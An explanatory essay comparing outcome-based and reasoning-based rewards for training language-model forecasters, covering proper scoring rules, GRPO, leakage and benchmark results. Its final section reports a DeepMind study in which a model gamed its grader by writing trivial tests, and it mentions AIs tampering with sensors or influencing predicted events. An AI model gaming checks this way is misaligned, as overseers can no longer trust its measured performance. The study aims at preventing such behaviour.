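# Rewarding AI forecasts by resolved outcomes or by judged reasoning

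## Forecasts, scores and the two ways to reward them

A forecasting model is a language model that reads evidence about an unsettled question and gives a probability for each possible answer. Developers can improve it with reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, a grader gives each one a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. Developers can base the reward on how well the stated probability matched what eventually happened, or they can have a person or another model judge the reasoning behind the forecast. The two methods can disagree, since a forecast can score badly despite careful reasoning or score well despite being a careless guess.

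Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained a model on 7,076 questions taken from the news. One example asks whether the Trump administration would officially announce, before March 1, 2026, that it was suspending or ending the 50% tariffs on imports from India. The model is given only articles published up to January 15, 2026. It writes out its reasoning (the rationale) and finishes with a probability, such as 0.2. A separate resolver, which is not shown the forecast, then reads later articles and records a 1 for Yes or a 0 for No, using criteria fixed in advance. This step is called resolution. The test is a backtest, because the events were already over when training began and the developers hid them from the model. It fails if information about the outcome reaches the model anyway, which is called leakage.

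Turtel and colleagues used an outcome reward, which they computed from the 0.2 and the resolution alone. A process reward would instead come from a judge who reads the rationale and ignores the outcome. On January 15, such a judge could already give credit for checking how often governments drop tariffs within six weeks, or take marks off for misquoting an article. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses "process reward" more narrowly, for models that score each intermediate step of an argument. Developers can also add the two rewards together. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system in which the main reward came from the outcome and a scorer could add a bonus for the quality of the explanation.

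### Scoring a probability

A forecaster's credence is the probability it actually gives to an event, which may differ from the probability it reports. For example, a weather forecaster may privately think rain is 70% likely but announce 90% to be on the safe side. The concept is less clear for a language model. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) assumes that explicit beliefs can be ascribed to the model, and counts a report as honest if it matches them.

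The most common score for a probability comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were "playing the system", choosing forecasts for their effect on the verification score and not because they believed them. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome. A report of 0.2 scores 0.04 if the answer is No and 0.64 if it is Yes. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Brier's own version adds up the errors on "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.)

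The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. It penalizes extreme mistakes much more harshly than the Brier score does. Someone who gave 1% to an event that then occurred has a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible, and a log score of −4.6. If they had said 0%, their log score would be minus infinity. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the log score is the negative of the loss that developers already use to train language models to predict text.

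Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often events happen, so events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier compared the two in a series of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained half the time. They were overconfident, though it did rain more often when they gave higher probabilities.

Calibration alone is a weak standard. In the data of Turtel and colleagues, 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the 965 held-out test questions resolved Yes. A forecaster who answered 27% to every test question would be calibrated to within 1.5 percentage points without distinguishing any question from another, and would have a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model's average calibration error was about 11 points, yet it had a better Brier score, 0.186, which training on the Brier score improved to 0.165. In *Strictly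 Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) describe the goal as sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for a yes-or-no question means how close they are to 0 or 1.

### Why the honest report scores best

Suppose a forecaster has credence q that an event will happen and reports p. By its own lights it will pay (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected penalty is

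E(p) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The derivative with respect to the report is

E′(p) = −2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p = 2(p − q).

This is negative while p is below q and positive once p is above it, so the penalty falls until the report reaches the credence and rises from there on. The minimum is at p = q and nowhere else. Rearranging the first formula shows what the forecaster is paying for:

E(p) = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

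The term q(1 − q) reflects the event's uncertainty and is the same whatever the forecaster reports. The term (p − q)² is a penalty for reporting a probability p that differs from the forecaster's credence q. A score whose expected value is best only when the forecaster reports its credence is called a strictly proper scoring rule.

A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21 if they report it honestly. Reporting 0.9 raises the expected penalty to 0.25, the same as reporting 0.5, and reporting 1.0 raises it to 0.30. The log score ranks the reports in the same order, as the table shows. The table's last column gives the chance of merely being on the right side of 50%.

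| Report, with a credence of 0.7 | Expected Brier penalty | Expected log score | Chance of being on the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.246 | −0.685 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.210 | −0.611 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.250 | −0.765 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.300 | minus infinity | 0.7 |

These are averages, and the overconfident forecaster does better on most single questions. The event happens seven times in ten, and then the forecaster who said 1.0 gets no penalty while the honest one gets 0.09. The other three times, the penalties are 1 for the overconfident forecaster and 0.49 for the honest one. Brier thought "a little experience" with the score would teach forecasters not to put down only zeros and ones. It does take some experience, because the penalty for overconfidence is large but rare.

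The last column shows a simpler reward, which gives the forecaster 1 for being on the right side of 50% and 0 otherwise. Every report above 0.5 then earns 0.7 on average. No report does better than the honest one, so Gneiting and Raftery class this "zero-one" score as proper. It is not strictly proper, because other reports do equally well, and a model trained on it would lose no reward by turning every 0.7 into 1.0.

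A reward for correct answers can distort a model's probabilities. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a decision model, says such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability". Suppose a model has credence q in Yes, but instead of printing a probability it answers at random, saying Yes with probability p, and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its expected reward is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). If q is 0.7, the model expects 0.58 from saying Yes 70% of the time and 0.70 from always saying Yes, so the reward pushes p to 1.

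Open-ended questions need one more adjustment. If a model may name any answer and state its confidence p, it can get a perfect plain Brier score by naming something absurd and giving it a probability of 0. The rule in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) prevents this by subtracting a further point for a wrong answer. A right answer earns −(1 − p)² and a wrong one earns −1 − p². The extra point does not depend on p, so the model still does best by reporting its credence, q. Its expected score is then q² − 1, which rises with q, so it should name the answer it finds most likely.

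### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the forecaster maximises its expected score, which economists call being risk neutral. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, describes this as an implicit assumption behind all proper scoring rules. Something as simple as a prize for any forecast with a Brier score under 0.02 would break it. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 should then report 0.9, which wins whenever the event happens. The honest report of 0.7 would score either 0.09 or 0.49, so it would never win. Nobody offers language models prizes of this kind, but a training algorithm can also change what the model maximises by rescaling the rewards, as the standard form of the most popular algorithm does.

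The guarantee that honest reports score best also requires that the report not affect the outcome, because the formula holds q fixed as p varies. Oesterheld and colleagues study forecasts that do affect the outcome, such as a published forecast of a bank run that leads people to withdraw their money. They show that the best-scoring report is then generally not honest.

Given these assumptions, the Brier and log scores belong to a large family. McCarthy described it in 1956 for events with finitely many outcomes, Savage developed the idea in 1971 as part of a theory of subjective probability, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave a rigorous general version. Each score in the family comes from a strictly convex function G of a probability, which is a curve that bends upward everywhere. A report of p earns G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the event happens and G(p) − pG′(p) if it does not. A forecaster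 with credence q then expects G(p) + G′(p)(q − p), which is the height at q of the line that touches the curve at p. The curve lies above each tangent line except at the point where they touch, so the forecaster expects the most by reporting q. Every strictly proper score for a yes-or-no question has this form, apart from some irregular cases with infinite values. The Brier score, with its sign reversed to make it a reward, comes from G(p) = −p(1 − p). The zero-one score comes from a V-shaped G made of two straight lines. All the tangents along a straight line coincide, so reports of 0.7 and 1.0 earn the same reward.

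### How a reward changes the model

Nothing so far explains how a number given to a forecast alters the model that wrote it. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words, so it also assigns some probability to each complete answer it could have written. A policy-gradient method works out which small change in the weights would make a given answer more likely. It then moves the weights in that direction by an amount that depends on how good the answer was:

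change in weights ∝ (how good the answer was) × (direction that makes the answer more likely).

If the first factor is negative, the weights move the other way and the answer becomes less likely. Brier rewards are penalties and never rise above zero, so using them unadjusted would make every answer the model tried less likely, with good answers reduced only slightly less than bad ones. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, usually an average reward of some kind, and the difference is called the advantage. Lambert shows that a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

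Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model answer the same question several times and uses the average reward as a baseline. Turtel and colleagues drew eight answers per question, but this example uses four. Suppose the model's answers to the tariff question give probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. If the question resolves No, their Brier rewards are −0.01, −0.04, −0.16 and −0.49, which average −0.175. Subtracting that average from each reward gives the advantages in the first column below. The second column shows the advantages if the question resolves Yes, and the third shows the average advantages over many similar questions, one in five of which resolves Yes.

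| Report | Advantage if No | Advantage if Yes | Average if one in five is Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.165 | −0.335 | +0.065 |
| 0.2 | +0.135 | −0.165 | +0.075 |
| 0.4 | +0.015 | +0.115 | +0.035 |
| 0.7 | −0.315 | +0.385 | −0.175 |

When a question resolves No, the lowest forecast in the group earns the most reward, and when it resolves Yes, the highest does. A forecast of 0.2 does best only on average, over many questions that each have a 20% chance of resolving Yes. This works even if the model has no representation of the Brier score and no goal of improving it. The proof about a forecaster maximising its expected score then becomes a statement about where the updates lead on average.

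Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues omit this step, as do Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *AlphaBet*, because it can shift the probability that the model is trained to forecast.

In its usual form, GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage. When the attempt that ended in 0.1 has an advantage of +0.165, the update makes its whole text more likely, including any sentence based on a misreading of an article. An outcome reward therefore trains the reasoning, but only as a whole and through the final probability. A process reward uses the same algorithm with the judge's grade in place of the score. The properness proof then doesn't apply, because it concerns a reward computed from a probability and an outcome, and the judge has not seen the outcome.

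### Honest reports and accurate ones

A strictly proper score gives the forecaster an incentive to report its actual credence, but that credence may still be poor. For example, a model that read two outdated articles about the tariffs may report its credence accurately and be badly wrong about the outcome.

Ye and colleagues make this precise for models that search for their own evidence. They compare three forecasts: the one supported by all the news available on the date, the one supported by the articles the model found, and the one the model reported. The information gap is the loss in expected score from the first to the second, and the reporting gap is the loss from the second to the third. On average, the two gaps add up to the model's whole shortfall against an ideal forecaster.

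Suppose the full record supports a probability of 0.8 on half of a group of questions and 0.2 on the other half, but the model's search finds nothing that distinguishes the halves. The model's best option is to report 0.5 every time, for an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. An ideal forecaster, who would report 0.8 or 0.2 according to the record, would have an expected penalty of 0.16. The difference of 0.09 is an information gap, which more candour would not close. If the model instead reports 0.9 on every question, its expected penalty rises to 0.41, and the increase of 0.16 is a reporting gap.

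But the name "reporting gap" covers two different faults. One model might weigh its evidence correctly, arrive at a credence of 0.5, and report 0.9. Another might misread the same evidence, arrive at a credence of 0.9, and report it honestly. Both receive an average penalty of 0.41, and comparing their reports with the outcomes cannot distinguish the two models, however many questions are included.

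## The case for rewarding resolved outcomes

Supporters of outcome rewards point out that a forecast can be checked once its outcome is known. Nobody could know on January 15, 2026 whether the United States would drop its tariffs on India by the end of February, but anyone who followed the news knew on March 1. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes time as a free source of labels, because a developer can write questions about events in the model's future and later look up what happened without paying an annotator. Reinforcement learning already worked well in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer at once. Software can't check a forecast of an election or a court ruling in advance, but the public result can later be used to check it.

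The same paper explains why its developers did not use a model as a judge. A judge of reasoning reads the same articles as the forecaster, so it can only give a second opinion on them, and its own biases enter the reward. A resolver reads articles published after the forecast. The resolver in *Future-as-Label* is also a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it makes mistakes. But it is not shown the forecasts, so the forecaster cannot raise its reward by writing in a style the resolver favors.

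This does not remove all bias. If a resolver recorded No whenever it failed to find a report, the forecaster would learn to lower its probabilities. Turtel and colleagues discard questions the resolver cannot settle with high confidence, which should reduce this bias.

Supporters also expect outcome-trained models to become better forecasters than the people who would otherwise have graded them. Suppose a judge believes that governments almost never drop tariffs within six weeks and gives its best marks to rationales that end near 5%, but such reversals actually happen 20% of the time. A process reward would train the forecaster toward 5%, while the Brier score would train it toward 20%, even if nobody can explain why 20% is right. An outcome reward therefore doesn't limit the forecaster to the grader's ability, though training may still fail to take it further.

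### Learning from single outcomes

One outcome is weak evidence about one forecast, and a sensible forecast of 20% gets a heavy penalty whenever the event happens. Supporters reply that pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, has the same problem. When the next word is a typo, the model gets a penalty even if its prediction was excellent. Pretraining works anyway because such accidents average out over an enormous number of words. Developers also shrink the updates to the model as training goes on, so late surprises, which are mostly chance, barely change it.

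The Brier score lets us work out how much averaging forecasting needs. Suppose events of some kind happen with probability q. One forecaster reports q and another reports q + d. On a question with outcome y, which is 1 or 0, the second forecaster's extra penalty is

(q + d − y)² − (q − y)² = d² + 2d(q − y).

The average of this is d², since y averages q. The standard deviation is 2d√(q(1 − q)), which is far larger than the average when d is small. Over n independent questions, the expected extra penalty reaches two standard errors when

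n = 16q(1 − q)/d².

If the true probability is 20%, it takes 64 questions to detect the error of a forecaster who says 40%, and 1,024 to detect the error of one who says 25%. Rewarding outcomes therefore corrects large errors much faster than small ones. The comparison with pretraining is right in principle, but pretraining supplies a label for every word, while the largest training set discussed below has about 110,000 questions.

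*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* raises a related difficulty with yes-or-no questions. Bad reasoning has about an even chance of reaching the right answer, and when it does, the training update reinforces it. This is one reason the developers trained their model mostly on questions like "Who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine?", where lucky guesses are rarer.

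### The claim that a forecaster is safer than an agent

Some supporters also favor resolved outcomes on safety grounds. Developers have had no direct way to reward true answers to open questions, so they have rewarded answers that match expert consensus or that users like. Meanwhile, they have put more and more effort into agents, which act on the world and can do more damage. Resolved outcomes would let a developer reward true answers directly and build a system that reads widely and gives probabilities but takes no action in the world. If its forecasts were much better than any human's, people could make far better decisions without giving an AI control over anything.

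A system that can only output a number can probably do less direct harm than an equally capable system with access to email and bank accounts. But this benefit comes from limiting what the system can do, and rewarding accuracy does not enforce that limit. Some of the forecasters described below already search the web or run their own code, and anyone can put an accurate forecaster inside an agent. A forecast may also influence the event it predicts, and a reward for accuracy does not discourage this.

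### What training has achieved

All the projects in the table rewarded forecasts according to resolved outcomes. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published by the AI lab Thinking Machines in March 2026, reports work by the forecasting company Mantic, which used the lab's training service. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on questions that were still open. Polymarket, which appears in several rows, is a prediction market where people bet real money on events, and Metaculus is a platform where forecasters compete for points and prizes.

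| Project | Base model | Training questions | Reward | Test | Before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10,000 from Polymarket, 100,000 generated | Brier | 1,265 Polymarket questions | Brier 0.215 → 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated from news | Log | 293 Metaculus questions; 500 generated | Brier 0.247 → 0.179; 0.243 → 0.198 |
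| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning* (OpenForecaster) | Qwen3-8B | about 52,000 generated from news, 2,000 from Metaculus | Accuracy plus Brier | 302 open-ended questions | Overtook gpt-oss-120b on Brier |
| Thinking Machines (Mantic) | gpt-oss-120b | about 10,000 generated | Brier | Metaculus AI tournament, Q2 2025 | Metaculus score 38.6 → 45.8 |
| Han and colleagues (FutureWorld) | Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters | 500 live questions a day for 8 days | Brier | 500 live questions | Better accuracy, Brier score and calibration |
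| Ye and colleagues (AlphaBet) | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 Polymarket events, 3,965 forecast dates | Brier | 230 Polymarket events; 343 from the FutureX benchmark | Brier 0.731 → 0.626; 0.612 → 0.528 |

Scores in different rows are not comparable because the questions differ in difficulty and AlphaBet's scores use the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2.

Turtel and colleagues' 2025 model read news headlines from before a randomly chosen date and gave a probability. If its output contained no valid probability, it got a training reward of −1, as bad as being certain and wrong. In testing, the penalty was only 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%. The harsher rule makes sense in training because, under the milder one, an unsure model would lose nothing by writing nonsense. The developers also showed the model each question only once, in date order, warning that repeating a question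 after its outcome is known leads to severe overfitting.

The trained model's headline score of 0.190 combines seven forecasts per question. OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model and probably ten to a hundred times larger, scored 0.202 with a single forecast. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so the trained model did better than o1 but clearly worse than the market.

Even so, the developers estimated that the model could have made money there. In their simulation, it bought one share of whichever side of each question its forecast implied was underpriced, paying an extra cent per share for costs. It made $52 on an outlay of $433, while the same strategy earned o1 $39. A model can profit despite scoring worse than the market because a bettor only needs to pick the right side of the price. Suppose the market puts an event at 50%, the model forecasts 90%, and such events happen 62% of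 the time. The model's expected Brier penalty is 0.314, worse than the market's 0.25, but it has paid 51 cents for a share worth 62 cents on average. Almost all the simulated profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%. Where the market was confident, the model did no better than chance against it. Because the simulation bought only one share per question, it doesn't show what larger bets would have earned.

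In *Future-as-Label*, training cut the Brier score on Metaculus questions by 27% and roughly halved the calibration error. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, a model seven times its size from the same family, which had a Brier score of 0.211. The median of seven forecasts from the untrained model scored only 0.239, so averaging cannot explain the gain. But the untrained model's score of 0.247 was barely better than answering 50% to every question, so some of the improvement probably came from fixing a very poor starting point. That part would be harder to repeat with a stronger model.

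OpenForecaster offers some evidence that the benefits of the training extend beyond one kind of question. Its developers tested whether its long-range forecasts obeyed the rules of probability, for instance whether the chances it gave an event and its opposite added up to 100%. Violations that a bettor could exploit fell by 44%, although the training did not directly reward consistency. Calibration also improved on general tests of factual knowledge and reasoning. But the gains were uneven. On a validation set from the *Guardian*, accuracy rose from 22% to 33% on 20 world-news questions and did not change on 37 sports questions.

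Mantic started from a stronger model. Metaculus rescales the log score so that forecasting 50% on every question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Mantic's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities its model gave to the true answers rose from about 65% to 69%. The higher score put it marginally ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and the other general models in the comparison. Forecasting 18.8% on every question, the share of Yes answers in the previous tournament, would have earned 22.3.

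### How much depends on the search

Most of these projects gathered the evidence before training began, so the model learned to read a fixed set of headlines or summaries but didn't learn what evidence to look for. An independent developer who trained forecasting models this way, first for a thesis at Oxford, found that they improved with more training up to a level that depended on how much information the summaries contained. Mantic's model, which also learned from research prepared in advance, stopped improving too.

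Better material seems to help with the training itself. Thinking Machines reports that gpt-oss-120b gained 7 points from training with Mantic's research and its tools for building probability distributions, but only 3 without them. Even after training, the model scored lower without them than the untrained model had with them. The OpenForecaster team found that adding news excerpts improved accuracy by 9 to 18% across different models, but the benefit levelled off after about five excerpts.

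The Oxford developer included search in the training by simulating an internet that stops on the forecast date. The model searches old copies of Wikipedia and a news archive, opens web pages saved by the Wayback Machine, and gets financial and search-trend data only up to that date. With these tools and a few thousand dollars' worth of training, DeepSeek V3.1 overtook much larger closed models on 100 resolved questions from the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament. Training with as few as three tool calls per question improved forecasts that used ten, which kept the cost down. One version won a few hundred dollars in live Metaculus competitions in March 2026, so the skill carried over to the real internet to some extent, though the developer says it still fell short of the best systems.

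Ye and colleagues took the same step with AlphaBet in October 2026 and measured its effect. Their model searches a dated news archive, reads articles and can run Python code. It forecasts each event on several dates, and every forecast gets its own reward when the event resolves. For comparison, they trained a version on the same events with one date each. That version scored 0.668 on the Polymarket test, and the version with several dates scored 0.626 (lower is better). The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, improving the score by 0.072, compared with 0.017 in the last three days. They don't add independent outcomes, though, because luck in how an event resolves affects every forecast of it.

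To find out where AlphaBet's gain came from, the team saved the articles that the model had found before and after training, then had several models forecast from each set without searching. Every model did better with the trained model's articles, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by 0.058 to 0.060. Learning to search therefore accounts for about a fifth of the improvement, and learning to turn articles into probabilities accounts for the rest. Much of that remainder, 0.035, appeared even when the models saw no articles, and probably reflects a correction to the model's default guesses more than better reading.

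This is more consistent with the plateau than it first appears. Evidence matters a great deal. The untrained GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.801 with no articles and 0.702 with the ones it had found. But a model can improve a lot on fixed evidence before it has extracted all the useful information, and most of AlphaBet's measured gain came from making better use of fixed evidence.

Training on fixed evidence can also hurt a model's forecasts once it has to search for itself. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method, which does not reward searching, and then gave it search tools. The trained model called them 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its Brier score improved on FutureX but worsened on the Polymarket test, from 0.731 to 0.765.

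### Leakage

Nearly all of these results are backtests, so they depend on hiding from the model everything that came after the forecast date. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the answer can leak. A search may return something written after the event, or the model may have learned the outcome in pretraining. For example, a current model asked who will win the 2022 World Cup will name Argentina with near certainty because it has already learned the result. Leakage from pretraining gets worse with every new model, because each one has training data from closer to the present.

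Restricting a search engine by date does not solve the first problem, because publishers update articles without changing the date and later events can affect how results are ranked. *HINDCAST* therefore uses a frozen archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments, and its software returns nothing from after the forecast date. Searching still improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models. Qwen3-32B, for example, went from 0.234 to 0.179. This is good evidence that retrieval helps with forecasting and not only with looking up answers. Searching would probably help less on ordinary questions, because *HINDCAST* used the known outcomes to select its markets and kept only 216 for which Reddit already contained strong evidence.

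Questions can give away their own answers. OpenForecaster's developers had a model write questions from news articles, and more than 40% of the questions it selected contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the forecaster worse, probably because it learned to rely on hints that the test did not contain. Training helped once the hints were removed, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 with only the hints removed. Some information is hard to remove even with full filtering. For example, a model asked who "will be confirmed" as prime minister by July 17 can infer that someone will be confirmed by that date.

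The selection of questions can also leak information about their outcomes. If a developer collects resolved questions of the form "Will this happen before 2027?" in mid-2026, most will have resolved Yes, because a question like this usually can't resolve No until the deadline. Turtel and colleagues dealt with this in 2025 by testing only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also made sure that every test forecast came after the last training question had resolved.

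Mantic's test lacks that last protection. Its training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, while its test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. Even if no test question appears in the training set, a model trained on how events in late 2025 turned out may have picked up facts that a forecaster in April 2025 could not have had. This may explain some of the 7-point gain, but how much is unknown. AlphaBet's result is less open to this problem because its training forecasts end in February 2026 and its tests begin in March.

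*Future-as-Label* has a smaller version of the pretraining problem. Its test forecasts start on February 1, 2025, but Qwen released Qwen3 in April and has published no official cutoff date for the model's training data. OpenForecaster's developers tested only on events from May onward for this reason. The untrained Qwen3-32B did little better than a coin flip on the *Future-as-Label* tests, which suggests that it hadn't memorized many answers.

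### Training on the live future

Han and colleagues avoid these problems by asking about things that have not happened yet, so there is no later information to leak. At eight each evening, their system gives the models 500 questions that should resolve the next day. The models search the live web and give a probability for each, and the system stores the whole record. The next evening it looks up the answers, computes the Brier rewards and updates the models.

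The team saved each model after every day of training and tested every version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from day to day for all three models. On a separate daily benchmark that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, some of the trained models beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

This approach is limited to a narrow kind of forecasting. Questions have to resolve within a day, such as whether Dallas's high temperature on April 18 will be 84 or 85°F. On average, the system discarded 36% of them because it could not find an answer in time. At that rate, eight days yield about 2,600 usable questions. The models could also look up betting odds, so they may have partly learned to find a market price and repeat it.

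### Small tests

Most of the test sets are too small to show which of two similar forecasters is better. The formula for telling two forecasters apart applies to testing as well as training. Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with a 20% chance of Yes. A forecaster must be off by about 16 percentage points on every question before the expected difference between its score and that of a forecaster who always answers 20% reaches two standard errors. If OpenForecaster's 302 questions were yes-or-no questions of this kind, the required error would be about 9 points.

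The larger improvements hold despite this. On the Polymarket test, AlphaBet's 95% interval (0.574 to 0.677) lies entirely below the untrained model's (0.685 to 0.777). Rankings among good forecasters are less certain. AlphaBet scored 0.626 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger general model, scored 0.624, which is effectively the same.

### Where AI forecasters stand at the end of 2026

AI systems have roughly caught up with expert human forecasters on the kinds of questions that tournaments ask. The fairest comparison comes from Metaculus, where ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. Each group's forecasts are combined, and the bots' score is zero if the two groups do equally well and negative if the bots do worse. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots scored −0.26, a difference easily explained by chance (p =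 0.935). They had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from there. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company, so it has an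 interest in the matter. In April it had also pointed out that superforecasters led by 80.3 to 75.8 on questions taken from prediction markets, but by July Cassi's system had passed them on those questions. The baseline objection still stands, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, which point in the same direction as ForecastBench's.

Other contests have had similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best humans.

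Outcome rewards do not explain all of this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes the leading forecasters as mostly specialised systems from start-ups, with general models about six months behind. Much of the specialisation is in how the systems search for information and combine forecasts. The maker of GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 Metaculus bot tournament, says it runs several research services in parallel and then asks commercially available models for forecasts. Cassi's system also combines several models. Mantic's bot beat most of the professionals in the fall 2025 Metaculus Cup without any fine-tuning.

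The same spring tournament shows how much the system built around a model now matters. Metaculus entered its own bots, most of which gave a general model a news summary and one standard prompt. Though one such bot had won the tournament in early 2025, none of Metaculus's bots reached the top ten in 2026. The best of them used GPT-5.1. But some current leaders train their own models. Torchcast, which held the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary ranking in July, combines its own models with commercial ones, so its rank doesn't show how much the training contributed.

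Mantic's results suggest a more modest role for trained models, as part of a combined forecast. The best combination of five forecasts it found used two from its trained gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The trained model was about as accurate as the others but made different mistakes, which made its forecasts worth adding to the average. Mantic chose this combination by its score on the test questions, so the exact weights may not be the best for new questions.

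Markets are still harder to beat. Training closed nearly half of AlphaBet's gap in log score to Polymarket's crowd, but the model still gave the true answer only about two thirds as much probability as the crowd did, by geometric mean. The results on ForecastBench are similar, even though it shows forecasters the current price on market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that after a correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 had improved on that price, and 442 had done worse than if they had copied it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to improving on it.

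## The case for rewarding judged reasoning

Outcome rewards have to wait until a question resolves, and many important questions won't resolve for years. The FutureWorld models learned from questions that resolved overnight, but a forecast of a vaccine's effects over the next thirty years could not be rewarded this way until the 2050s. The best-known argument for grading the reasoning instead comes from *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, an essay that Stuhlmüller and Byun published in April 2022 for Ought, the research organization that built the AI research assistant Elicit.

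People often trust a result because of the reasoning behind it, without having seen how similar cases turned out. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists estimate the age of the first stone tools from minerals in the surrounding sediment, although nobody can look up the true date.

Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted AI systems to earn trust in the same way. Their method, factored cognition, splits a long task into short ones that a person can understand. For example, someone deciding whether to take iron supplements would first make the question specific and search for papers. They would then check whether each paper studied similar people, whether it was a randomized trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias was acceptable. They would discard the papers that failed and combine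 the rest into an answer, or broaden the question if none were left. People can demonstrate or grade each of these small tasks now, even if it takes years to find out whether the final answer was right.

The essay claims two advantages for this approach. First, it works where outcome data is hard or impossible to get, and the essay's first example is "multi-year and multi-decade forecasting". Second, it leaves no outcome measure to game. A system rewarded on a measurable stand-in for what its developer wants may raise the measure by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. This second advantage is smaller for forecasting than for most tasks, because the resolver reads public reports that the forecaster did not write. A forecaster could still raise its score by influencing the event, and process rewards may or may not remove that incentive.

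Stuhlmüller and Byun also admitted that, on any single metric, a developer can almost always beat a process-based system with end-to-end training, which adjusts every part of a system to improve the final result. The parts then stop doing the separate jobs that people understood, as happened in computer vision and language processing. The two hoped a process-based system could protect itself by rejecting changes that make its parts harder to understand. A commenter on the forum version of Ought's essay doubted this, because the people maintaining the system would face strong pressure to drop such a rule. The results of outcome training so far support the commenter. Developers have successfully trained on the score where forecasting questions resolve quickly, so Ought's case is strongest for questions that take longer to resolve.

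### Approval before the consequences

Researchers at Google DeepMind later turned a related idea into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. MONA rewards each step only with

reward for a step = immediate reward + approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what the step leads to. A model trained this way can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight rather than from the plans' results.

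The team tested this in three small environments designed so that a model could earn reward by cheating. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader rewarded the tests for being correct but did not check whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training led the model to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high even though its code did badly on proper tests. MONA used the same rewards but did not pass the reward for the code back to the test-writing step. The model trained this way had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

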